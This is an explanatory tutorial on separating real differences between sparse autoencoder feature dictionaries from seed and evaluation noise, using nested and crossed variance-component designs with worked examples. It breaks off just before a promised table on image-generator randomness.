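# Variance Decomposition for Learned Features: Separating Real Differences from Evaluation Artifacts

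## Feature dictionaries and why two of them can differ

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. An SAE learns a long list of patterns and rebuilds each signal from a few of them. Researchers call each pattern a feature (or a "latent") and the whole list a dictionary.

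Researchers often want to compare dictionaries. A team may train one on a language model and another on a compressed or fine-tuned copy to see what changed inside the model, or it may compare two kinds of SAE on the same model. But dictionaries can differ even when nothing of interest has changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, varied only the random starting weights, and found that two such dictionaries shared just 30% of their features.

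### Activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a vector of $d$ numbers that every layer updates. In each layer, attention heads first move information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector after a given layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything added by the layers so far, and this sum is called the residual stream. An activation is one token's vector at a chosen point in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of one MLP. In GPT-2 Small, an early model that SAE researchers still often use, these activations have 768 entries.

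Most entries of an activation vector don't stand for one thing, and a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the $d$-dimensional space, and that a model can represent many more directions than it has dimensions because only a few are in use on any one token. There is decent evidence that some concepts work this way, but also evidence of representations that are not linear at all. SAEs are built on the linear assumption and are used to find the directions.

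### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

Write $h$ for the activation. The SAE first encodes it into a much longer vector $z$ with one entry per feature, and then decodes $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. Multiplying that row by $h$ measures how strongly the activation points along it, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. A feature is active on a token when its entry in $z$ is above zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction. If only features 12 and 407 are active, with values 3.0 and 0.5, the rebuilt activation is three times direction 12, plus half of direction 407, plus the constant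 $b_{\text{dec}}$.

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses eight times the activation width. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) uses 3,072 to 24,576 features on GPT-2 Small, which is 4 to 32 times the activation width. The largest SAE trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) has 16 million features.

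Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, batch after batch, to lower a loss averaged over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared distance on the left measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. $S(z)$ is a penalty for using too many features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. These two goals pull against each other, since a rebuild with more features in play is nearly always more accurate. Three ways of enforcing sparsity come up again and again:

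- L1 sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the entries of $z$, so that training pushes every entry toward zero and many arrive there.
- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each activation, setting the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest entries across a whole batch of $n$ activations, so that one token may use more than $k$ features and another fewer.

(After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to a single fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's features would depend on which other tokens happened to share its batch.)

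An SAE can lower its L1 penalty without becoming sparser. Halving every entry of $z$ and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves $\hat{h}$ unchanged. The standard remedy, as Bussmann and colleagues note, is to fix the length of each decoder direction at one. This also makes dictionaries easier to compare, because their columns then differ only in direction.

### Why features have no fixed order

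Feature 407 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 407 in another, because standard SAEs don't put their features in any set order. The reconstructed activation is a sum, which is the same in any order. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. If the rows of the encoder are permuted and the columns of the decoder are permuted to match, the SAE keeps the same features and computes exactly the same function, although its weight matrices may look completely different. A dictionary of n features has n! such orderings. Some newer designs do impose an order, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) introduces one of them. To judge whether two dictionaries agree, a researcher must first decide which feature in one to compare with which feature in the other.

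If training always found the same set of features, two dictionaries would differ only in the order of their features, which is easy to correct. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compare an SAE trained on a full sample of activations with one trained on a random fraction of it. They prove that the two sets of features converge as the sample grows if both runs have the same objective, both samples estimate that objective well, training gets close to the best achievable loss, and the best solution is unique apart from reordering. The last two conditions are the doubtful ones. The SAE loss has many local optima, so runs that start in different places can stop in different places. The best solution may also not be unique, because when the underlying directions lie close together, several distinct sparse combinations can produce the same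 activation with nearly the same loss.

### Matching features

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For decoder directions of length one it is simply the dot product. Most authors count two features as a match when the cosine reaches 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. That sounds lax, but intuitions from two or three dimensions mislead here: in a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, by a formula that Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, give. The 0.7 is still a convention. Borobia and colleagues report every cutoff from 0.5 to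 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with 0.7 as the main one.

A cutoff needs a pairing rule to go with it, and there are several.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of dictionary A with the most similar feature in B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, prefer this rule because it takes little compute and gives each feature its own result. However, several features of A can match the same feature of B, and the result can change when A and B swap roles.

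Mutual nearest neighbours are pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. Borobia and colleagues use this as their main measure because they consider it the most conservative.

One-to-one matching gives every feature of A its own partner in B. The Hungarian algorithm, a classic method for assignment problems, finds the pairing $P$ that makes the total similarity

$$\sum_j \cos\big(d^A_j,\, d^B_{P(j)}\big)$$

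as large as possible without trying every ordering. (Borobia and colleagues also use a greedy version, which pairs off the most similar two features, then the most similar two among those left, and so on.) Every feature gets a partner under this rule, even a feature with no real counterpart, so the cutoff has to sort the good pairs from the leftovers.

A toy case shows how far these rules can part ways. Let the three features of A all lie in one plane, at angles of 10, 30 and −20 degrees. Let B have features at 0 and 70 degrees in the same plane, and a third that sticks straight out of it. The cosines are:

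| | B1 (0°) | B2 (70°) | B3 (out of plane) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (10°) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A2 (30°) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0 |
| A3 (−20°) | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Every feature of A has B1 as its nearest neighbour, with a similarity above the 0.7 cutoff, so the match rate from A to B is 100%. From B to A, B1 and B2 have a match but B3 does not, so the rate is 67%. Only A1 and B1 are each other's best match, so the mutual rate is 33%. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 1.75, and two of those three pairs clear the cutoff. These results also change with the cutoff.

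| Cutoff | Nearest, A to B | Nearest, B to A | Mutual | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The ranking of the rules isn't fixed either. The Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity, not the number of good pairs. Suppose one pair of features has a similarity of 0.95 and the two remaining features have a similarity of 0.40, for a total of 1.35. If swapping partners gives two pairs at 0.69, the algorithm will swap them because the total rises to 1.38. At a cutoff of 0.7, it then finds no matches, whereas the mutual rule would have kept the pair at 0.95.

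Authors also differ in what they feed into the rule. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, on encoder vectors and on decoder vectors, and call a feature shared only if both runs pick the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook adopt this strict definition but take the absolute value of the cosine, so a feature pointing in exactly the opposite direction counts as a perfect match. They report rates both for all features and for "alive" ones, meaning those whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead when it has not been active in 10 million tokens. If a large part of a dictionary is dead, whether the denominator includes dead features can by itself change the match rate considerably.

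All of these rules compare only directions. A feature also has a pattern of activity, the set of tokens on which it is active. Li (2026) points out in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that two features can add the same direction while being active on different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity in direction and similarity in activity do not constrain each other, even with perfect reconstruction. Two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active together, or a cosine of 0 and always be active together in fixed proportion.

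### Where a difference can come from

Between the training of a language model and a published number about its features there are seven places where a difference can enter. In the order in which they occur:

1. The model's own training. Retraining the same language model from another seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, gives different weights and hence different activations. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built a collection for studying this, with nine new training runs at each of five model sizes. Their seeds control both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches.

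2. The activation sample. An SAE never trains on all possible activations, only on those from some body of text, and both the amount and the selection are up to the researcher. Ghosh and colleagues vary the budget from 5 million tokens to 500 million and also compare random selection with a method that favours activations far from the ones already chosen.

3. The dictionary's starting weights. This is the random draw from which SAE training sets out, and the only thing that differed between the dictionaries in the Llama example. Paulo and Belrose fed their SAEs the same data in the same order.

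4. The dictionary's data order. The same activations can arrive in a different sequence and in different batches. In many experiments a single seed sets this together with the starting weights, so "we changed the seed" can mean one change or two.

5. The dictionary's architecture and settings. These include the sparsity rule, the number of features, the value of $k$ or $\lambda$ and the length of training, and also smaller defaults, such as whether the decoder begins as a mirror image of the encoder. Size matters in a particular way. A feature for the word "bank" in a small dictionary may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks in a larger dictionary, and then no one-to-one rule can pair it properly.

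6. The matching rule: the vectors that go in, the pairing method, the cutoff and the denominator.

7. The scoring pipeline. Many comparisons rest on an interpretability score and not on matching. A language model reads some text on which a feature is active and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) lists ingredients that could move such a score while the feature stays the same, among them the body of text, the examples that happen to come up in the sample, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description.

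The matching rule and the scoring pipeline are part of the protocol, which is everything a researcher chooses after training. They can change a reported number without changing either dictionary's weights. Starting weights and data order are random and would be drawn again in another run. A difference that comes from the model's training, the activation sample or the SAE's settings may be what a researcher wants to measure or a nuisance, depending on the comparison being made.

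Suppose a team trains one dictionary on a model and another on its fine-tuned copy, and 40% of the features have no match. Fine-tuning may have changed those features. It is also possible that the two SAEs started from different random weights and 40% would have gone unmatched even if both had been trained on the original model, or that the matching cutoff was strict. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about comparisons of SAE designs. If two designs differ by less than two seeds of one design do, nobody can confidently credit the design, and few published comparisons have checked this rigorously. Statisticians call the part of the total spread that comes from one source a variance component, and a single number like that 40% cannot be divided into its components after the fact. Interpreting a reported difference between dictionaries therefore requires finding out which of the seven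 sources it came from.

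## Nested and crossed designs, with a worked example

Researchers can separate the sources of a difference if they repeat the steps that involve chance and keep every score. In an invented example, a team wants to know whether model B's features are easier to explain than model A's. It trains three dictionaries on each model, using six unrelated seeds that set both the starting weights and the data order. It then runs the scoring pipeline twice on every dictionary, each time on a new random sample of text. Each of these runs is an evaluation draw. A dictionary's score is the average interpretability score of its features.

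| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, dictionary 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Model A, dictionary 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Model A, dictionary 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model B, dictionary 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Model B, dictionary 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Model B, dictionary 3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Model A averages 0.703 and model B 0.773, a difference of 0.07. Two draws on one dictionary differ by only 0.02, but two dictionaries of the same model differ by as much as 0.12.

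### Which spread to test against

This design is nested: each dictionary belongs to one model, and each draw to one dictionary. Dictionary 1 of model A has nothing in common with dictionary 1 of model B except its label. The matching statistical model is a sum:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + m_i + d_{j(i)} + e_{k(ij)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $m_i$ is the shift due to model $i$, $d_{j(i)}$ is the further shift due to dictionary $j$ within that model, and $e_{k(ij)}$ is the remaining shift due to draw $k$. The variances of these three shifts, $\sigma_m^2$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, are the variance components.

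Analysis of variance uses mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that can vary independently. For the model row, each of the twelve scores belongs to a model whose average is 0.035 from the overall mean, so the sum of squares is 12 × 0.035² = 0.0147. Two models give one degree of freedom, so the mean square is also 0.0147.

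| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0147 | 1 | 0.0147 | $\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_d^2 + 6\sigma_m^2$ |
| Dictionary within model | 0.0247 | 4 | 0.00617 | $\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_d^2$ |
| Draw within dictionary | 0.0012 | 6 | 0.0002 | $\sigma_e^2$ |

The last column gives the average value each mean square would have over many repetitions of the whole experiment. The 2 is the number of draws per dictionary, and the 6 is the number of scores per model.

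The team could easily make the mistake of treating the six scores of each model as independent measurements. It would then pool the two lower rows into one error term, (0.0247 + 0.0012) / 10 = 0.00259, and divide the model's mean square by it. This would give F = 5.68, with p about 0.04, and the team would conclude that model B has more interpretable features.

That denominator is wrong. If the two models did not differ ($\sigma_m^2 = 0$), the model mean square would still have an expected value of $\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_d^2$, because each model's average depends on which three dictionaries it happened to get. Only the dictionary row has the same expected value, and dividing by it gives F = 0.0147 / 0.00617 = 2.38, with p about 0.20. (A t-test on the six dictionary means gives the same p.) A difference of 0.07 between two sets of three dictionaries is not unusual when dictionaries vary this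 much.

Statisticians call the mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert's definition, quoted in *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, covers experiments where "treatments are not replicated (though samples may be)" and those whose replicates are not independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of one treated rat and one untreated rat, with 100 brain cells measured from each. A t-test with n = 200 cannot distinguish the effect of the treatment from the natural difference between the two rats. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes a less obvious case, with four treatments for an industrial process, five machines per treatment and six measurements per machine. An analyst could easily compute each treatment's standard error from its 30 measurements, with 29 degrees of freedom, but only the five machines are independent, so there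 are four degrees of freedom. Biologists still make this mistake in single-cell studies, where tests that count every cell as an independent observation can push the rate of false discoveries far above its nominal level, according to *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*.

Features from the same dictionary are not independent samples for comparing models, because they share starting weights, data order and a training run. Suppose a team trains one dictionary on each of two models and scores 10,000 features from each. If the team treats the 20,000 scores as independent, it will find almost any difference statistically significant, even though its sample size for comparing the models is one dictionary per model.

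### From mean squares to variance components

The expected mean squares also provide the estimates. Set each observed mean square equal to its formula and solve from the bottom row up:

$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = 0.0002$$

$$\hat\sigma_d^2 = \frac{0.00617 - 0.0002}{2} = 0.00298$$

$$\hat\sigma_m^2 = \frac{0.0147 - 0.00617}{6} = 0.00142$$

They add up to 0.0046. Differences between models make up 31% of that, differences between dictionaries of one model 65%, and evaluation draws 4%.

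Because these estimates come from subtraction, they can be negative, even though a variance cannot. The usual response is to report zero. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for evolving AI agents, uses this kind of nested estimate to separate run-to-run variance from evaluation noise, and gets a negative estimate of run-to-run variance in 9 of its 117 configurations. A zero here means that the runs differed no more than expected from evaluation noise alone. It is not evidence that runs never differ, and Gelman warns that treating the zero as a known value makes later estimates look more precise than they are.

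The arithmetic above needs balanced data, with the same number of draws for every dictionary. When a training run crashes or a score goes missing, most people switch to restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood uses the variances that make the observed scores most probable. These estimates tend to be too low because the method treats the estimated averages as if they were the true ones. In the simplest case, it divides a sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$. REML first removes the averages from the data and then fits the variances to what remains. On balanced data with no negative estimates, it agrees with the mean-square method, so it would give the same three components here. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on simulated ratings by language models, found that the two methods gave identical results to three decimals. Deleting 3%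 of the ratings at random then changed no REML estimate by more than 0.001.

REML is usually used within a mixed-effects model, which estimates averages and variance components together. Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, were early to apply such a model to machine-learning experiments. They trained three image classifiers a total of 9,000 times, varying the optimizer, the seed and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and repeating each exact configuration ten times. Their estimated variances are 0.00179 for hyperparameters, 0.00003 for the seed and 0.00043 for the remainder, or roughly 79%, 1% and 19% of the total. In that experiment, rerunning a single configuration with many seeds would have shown very little of the variation.

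### What two models and three dictionaries can support

Textbooks divide factors into fixed and random, but Gelman counts five definitions of the distinction, several of them incompatible. For comparing dictionaries, it is helpful to classify factors by the conclusion someone wants to draw. If the conclusion is about two particular models, such as a model and its fine-tuned copy, then model is a fixed factor and the quantity of interest is the difference of 0.07. If the models are a sample of those the same training procedure might have produced, then model is a random factor and the quantity of interest is its variance. Dictionary seed is nearly always a random factor, because researchers rarely want to draw conclusions about a particular seed.

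The F-test in the example is the same either way, but its conclusion extends only to what was replicated. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT with different starting weights and data orders because a single copy supports claims only about itself. Suppose that model B differs from model A in its training data, and the team wants to know how such data affects features in general. The team then has only one model per condition, as in the two-rat experiment, and adding dictionaries does not increase the number of models.

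Variance estimates are also poor when a factor has few levels. The dictionary component in the example has four degrees of freedom. Its square root, the typical deviation of a dictionary from its model's average, is estimated at 0.055, with the usual chi-squared interval running from about 0.03 to 0.16. For the model component, which has one degree of freedom, the same calculation gives an interval from zero to about 1.6, even though the score cannot exceed 1. The statement "31% of the variance is due to the model" is therefore arithmetically correct but provides almost no information about models in general. Gelman points out that with enough data we can know any two groups very well and still know next to nothing about the population they came from.

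In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) collected rules of thumb for how many levels a grouping factor needs to be treated as random. They found five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, with no systematic analysis behind any of them as far as they knew. They suggest starting with a mixed model however few levels there are, and treating the grouping factor as fixed if a variance is estimated as exactly zero. Having few levels is less of a problem for comparing averages than for estimating variance. In the simulations of *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having fewer than five groups could bias the estimated variance between groups, but it did not necessarily make the estimated effects more biased. The number of dictionaries needed therefore depends on the goal, since three seeds may be enough to detect a large difference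 in means but too few to measure how much dictionaries vary.

### Reliability and how to spend a budget

The intraclass correlation (ICC) condenses the components into one number, the share of score variance that belongs to the things being measured:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{object}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The ICC depends on what counts as the object. If the team wants to rank dictionaries of one model, the object is the dictionary, and the ICC of a single score is 0.00298 / (0.00298 + 0.0002) = 0.94. If it wants to rank models, dictionary variance counts as error, and the ICC of a single score drops to 0.31. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends the ICC for machine-learning evaluations and cites a scale on which values under 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent.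 On that scale, the same twelve scores have excellent reliability for ranking dictionaries but poor reliability for ranking models, so an ICC means little unless the object is named.

*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) checks the ICC before interpreting any effect. It measures several effects of how developers combine training data, each with five training seeds. The ICC was 0.80 for the effect of the data's composition and 0.52 for the effect of its order. For the effect of its arrangement, the ICC was only 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The arrangement effect was positive in 97 cases and negative in 81, and averaging it would have meant averaging noise.

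Psychologists developed generalizability theory to go one step further, from estimated components to a better design. They call the first experiment, which estimates the components, a G-study. In the D-study that follows, they put those components into a formula for the error of designs that nobody has run yet. For the difference between two models with $D$ dictionaries each and $R$ draws per dictionary, the formula is

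$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{DR}\right)}$$

The example design, with $D = 3$ and $R = 2$, has a standard error of 0.045. Using one dictionary per model and 100 draws raises it to 0.077, while using ten dictionaries with one draw each lowers it to 0.025 with a tenth as many scores. More draws shrink only the second term, so even infinitely many draws on a single dictionary would leave the standard error at 0.077.

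Dictionaries cost more than draws, of course. If training one costs $c_d$ and scoring it once costs $c_e$, a little calculus gives the number of draws per dictionary that buys the most precision for a given budget:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c_d}{c_e} \cdot \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_d^2}}$$

If a dictionary costs 100 times as much as a draw, this comes to 2.6. Even then, two or three draws are enough, and the rest of the money is better spent on more dictionaries.

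Evaluations that use a language model as a judge have the same problem. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 judgments and showed that adding test questions cannot raise a single judge's reliability above a ceiling, because that judge's preferences for particular systems do not average out over questions. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges as the reference and 0.80 with only the six current ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that conventional standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. On a safety benchmark, a D-study projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination with eight repeats would gain only another 5%, at 120 times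 the cost.

### Crossed designs

Nobody can cross dictionaries with models, because each dictionary learns from one model's activations. But researchers can reuse the same seeds for both models, and they can score every dictionary on the same texts with the same explaining model. If every level of one factor meets every level of another, the factors are crossed. For models and seeds, the equation becomes

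$$y_{ijk} = \mu + m_i + s_j + (ms)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

The term $s_j$ is what seed $j$ does to both models alike. The interaction $(ms)_{ij}$ is what it does to model $i$ in particular. If seed 2 lowers every score by 0.05, that is a seed effect. If it lowers the scores of model A and leaves those of model B alone, part of that is an interaction. (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* applies the crossed approach to explanation scores, a case for a later section.)

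A popular alternative is to vary one source at a time. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did this on five tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using 200 seeds for each source and holding everything else constant. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. This method works well for finding the big sources, but it cannot detect interactions because no two sources change together. The paper notes that the separate variances do not add up to the total.

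Even when the factors are crossed, measuring an interaction requires more than one score per cell. Suppose the team scores each combination of model and seed once. Seed 2 scores 0.10 below seed 1 in model A, and the two seeds tie in model B. Seed 2 may suit model A badly, or that one evaluation may have drawn difficult texts. The data determine only the sum of the interaction $(ms)_{ij}$ and the error $e_{ijk}$, so every way of dividing that sum fits equally well. Hagmann and colleagues therefore define their residual as including the interaction. The team can still test the difference between models, because the combined term is the correct error term for that test, but it cannot tell whether more draws would make the comparison more precise.

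Anand ran every judgment three times for this reason. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical because the service that delivered the judges' answers was returning stored responses, which would have made run-to-run noise look like zero.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, shows how much a second run per cell can change the conclusions. The experiment combined five changes to a small language model in 16 selected ways. One seed gave 16 results for estimating 16 effects, which left nothing for measuring noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround, which assumes that most effects are close to zero and treats their spread as noise. This put the variation between runs at about 0.020 (in units of the training loss). Repeating all 16 combinations with a second seed, plus a few extra runs of one of them, lowered the estimate to 0.0036, so most of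 the supposed noise had been real effects. Only three of the five changes clearly mattered under the first estimate, but a fourth and several interactions also did under the second. Repetition could not separate each interaction between two changes from the interaction between the other three, because Sengupta ran only half of the 32 possible combinations.

### Pairing dictionaries by seed

Suppose the team had used three seeds instead of six, so that each dictionary of model A shared a seed with the same-numbered dictionary of model B. The team could then subtract scores within each pair. The differences are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.07, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.01/√3 = 0.0058. That gives t = 12.1 on two degrees of freedom, with p about 0.007. The scores are the same as before, but p has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.007.

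The formula for a paired difference over $n$ seeds shows where the precision comes from:

$$\text{Var}(\bar y_B - \bar y_A) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the dictionary means for each model, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' means across seeds. If $\rho$ is zero, the last term vanishes and pairing doesn't reduce the variance. The paired test then has less power, because it has two degrees of freedom instead of four. In the example, $\rho$ is above 0.999, and nearly all the variance between dictionaries cancels.

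Correlations that high do occur. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using 22 shared seeds, and found correlations ranging from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the 95% interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without. Sharma tentatively suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely decides which. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) pairs runs by data split. In one comparison the correlation was 0.993, and the interval excluded zero even though the effect was well within the run-to-run variation. In another the correlation was 0.675 and the interval included zero.

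For dictionaries, pairing assumes first of all that a shared seed has a shared effect. That is plausible when both SAEs have the same shape, start from the same weights and read the same texts in the same order. If the two models have activations of different widths, the same seed number may produce weights that have nothing to do with each other. Sellam and colleagues advise assuming zero correlation when there is no such link between runs. That errs on the safe side unless the true correlation is negative, in which case pairing would increase the variance. (Shared starting weights also carry a risk of their own, which a later section takes up: they can make dictionaries look alike for reasons unrelated to the models.)

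The team must also fix the pairs before it sees the scores, because sorting both columns and then pairing them creates an artificial correlation. If the pairs had been 0.71 with 0.83, 0.65 with 0.78 and 0.75 with 0.71, the mean difference would still be 0.07, but p would be about 0.33.

Three pairs are too few to check the t-test's assumption that the differences are normally distributed. A sign-flip test avoids that assumption by calculating how often random signs would produce a mean this large, but with three pairs its two-sided p-value cannot go below 0.25. The standard deviation of 0.01 is also suspiciously small, since the evaluation draws alone should have produced about 0.014. Using 0.014 lowers t to 8.6, which is still a strong result, but it suggests that the p-value of 0.007 was somewhat low by chance.

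The paired test checks whether model B scores higher than model A on average when both dictionaries start from the same seed. A single published dictionary for model B may still score lower than one for model A. With unrelated seeds, the difference between two single dictionaries has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so under a normal distribution model B's would score higher only about four times in five.

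### An audit with thirty seeds

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applied the crossed model to reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. It compared an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, with an MLP, which has no memory. Each agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, while seeing only the area in front of it. Both networks trained on the same 30 seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the training maps and the random choice of actions. Reveron-Fonseca tested every trained agent on the same 64 maps, then replayed the test three times with new random actions. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the MLP in 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on the other.

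For each agent, the model splits the outcome for seed $s$, map $p$ and replay $r$ as

$$y_{spr} = \mu + a_s + b_p + (ab)_{sp} + e_{spr}$$

For the MLP, the estimated single-episode variances are 0.0032 for seed, 0.0911 for map, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for replay noise. A run's score averages 64 maps, so the variance in scores between seeds is 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.0055. Replay noise makes up 37% of that variance, compared with 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the paired gap, so most of the variance between seeds reflects real differences.

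A different summary of the same runs did much worse. Researchers often report whether an agent "acquired" a task, which here meant reaching 75% success at two consecutive checks during training. Replay noise accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, and replaying the saved agents reversed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. The two measures therefore need different remedies:

| Measure | Seeds to detect a 10-point gap, one evaluation | The same, three evaluations |
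|---|---|---|
| Final success | 11 | 9 |
| Task acquired (yes or no) | 93 | 46 |

Both agents faced the same 64 maps, so a hard map lowers both scores and its effect largely cancels in the comparison, but it does not cancel for a claim about new maps. Measuring the gap between the agents to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed maps and 178 for maps in general. Measuring the MLP's own success rate on new maps that precisely would require more maps, however many seeds were used, because the map term alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points either way.

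These results showed that the gap was real, but not that memory caused it. The LSTM was also almost four times as large, and it could count the steps of an episode, which is useful when time is limited and the reward shrinks with every step. Reveron-Fonseca then trained further agents and tested them on 64 new maps. The LSTM reached 95.0% and the small MLP reached 61.9%. The small MLP reached 90.7% when it received the current step number as an extra input.

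## Separating sources of randomness in network training

In the audit with thirty seeds, each seed set three random choices together, so the variance between seeds combines the effects of all three. To separate these effects, researchers give each source of randomness its own seed and vary the seeds independently. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) did this for image generators in *The FID Lottery*.

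### Three sources in an image generator

Their score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual quality measure for image generators. It compares 50,000 generated images with a set of real photographs. An older image classifier, Inception-V3, turns every image into a vector of features, and the researcher then fits a Gaussian distribution to each of the two clouds of vectors. With means $\mu_R, \mu_G$ and covariances $\Sigma_R, \Sigma_G$ for the real and generated images, the score is

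$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_R - \mu_G \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the centres of the clouds and the second compares their spreads. Lower is better.

Training these generators involves three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the data order, and the training noise. At every step, the procedure mixes fresh noise into the images, and the network learns how to get from noise back to an image.

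Dufour and colleagues first trained 25 networks with all three sources varying, and scored each network on ten separate sets of generated images. The networks' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.438. Scores for image sets from the same network had a standard deviation of only 0.137. Generating more images from one network therefore leaves most of the uncertainty, as does adding more evaluation draws for one dictionary.

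They then varied each source in turn while holding the other two fixed. The last two columns give variances and shares calculated from the standard deviations they reported.

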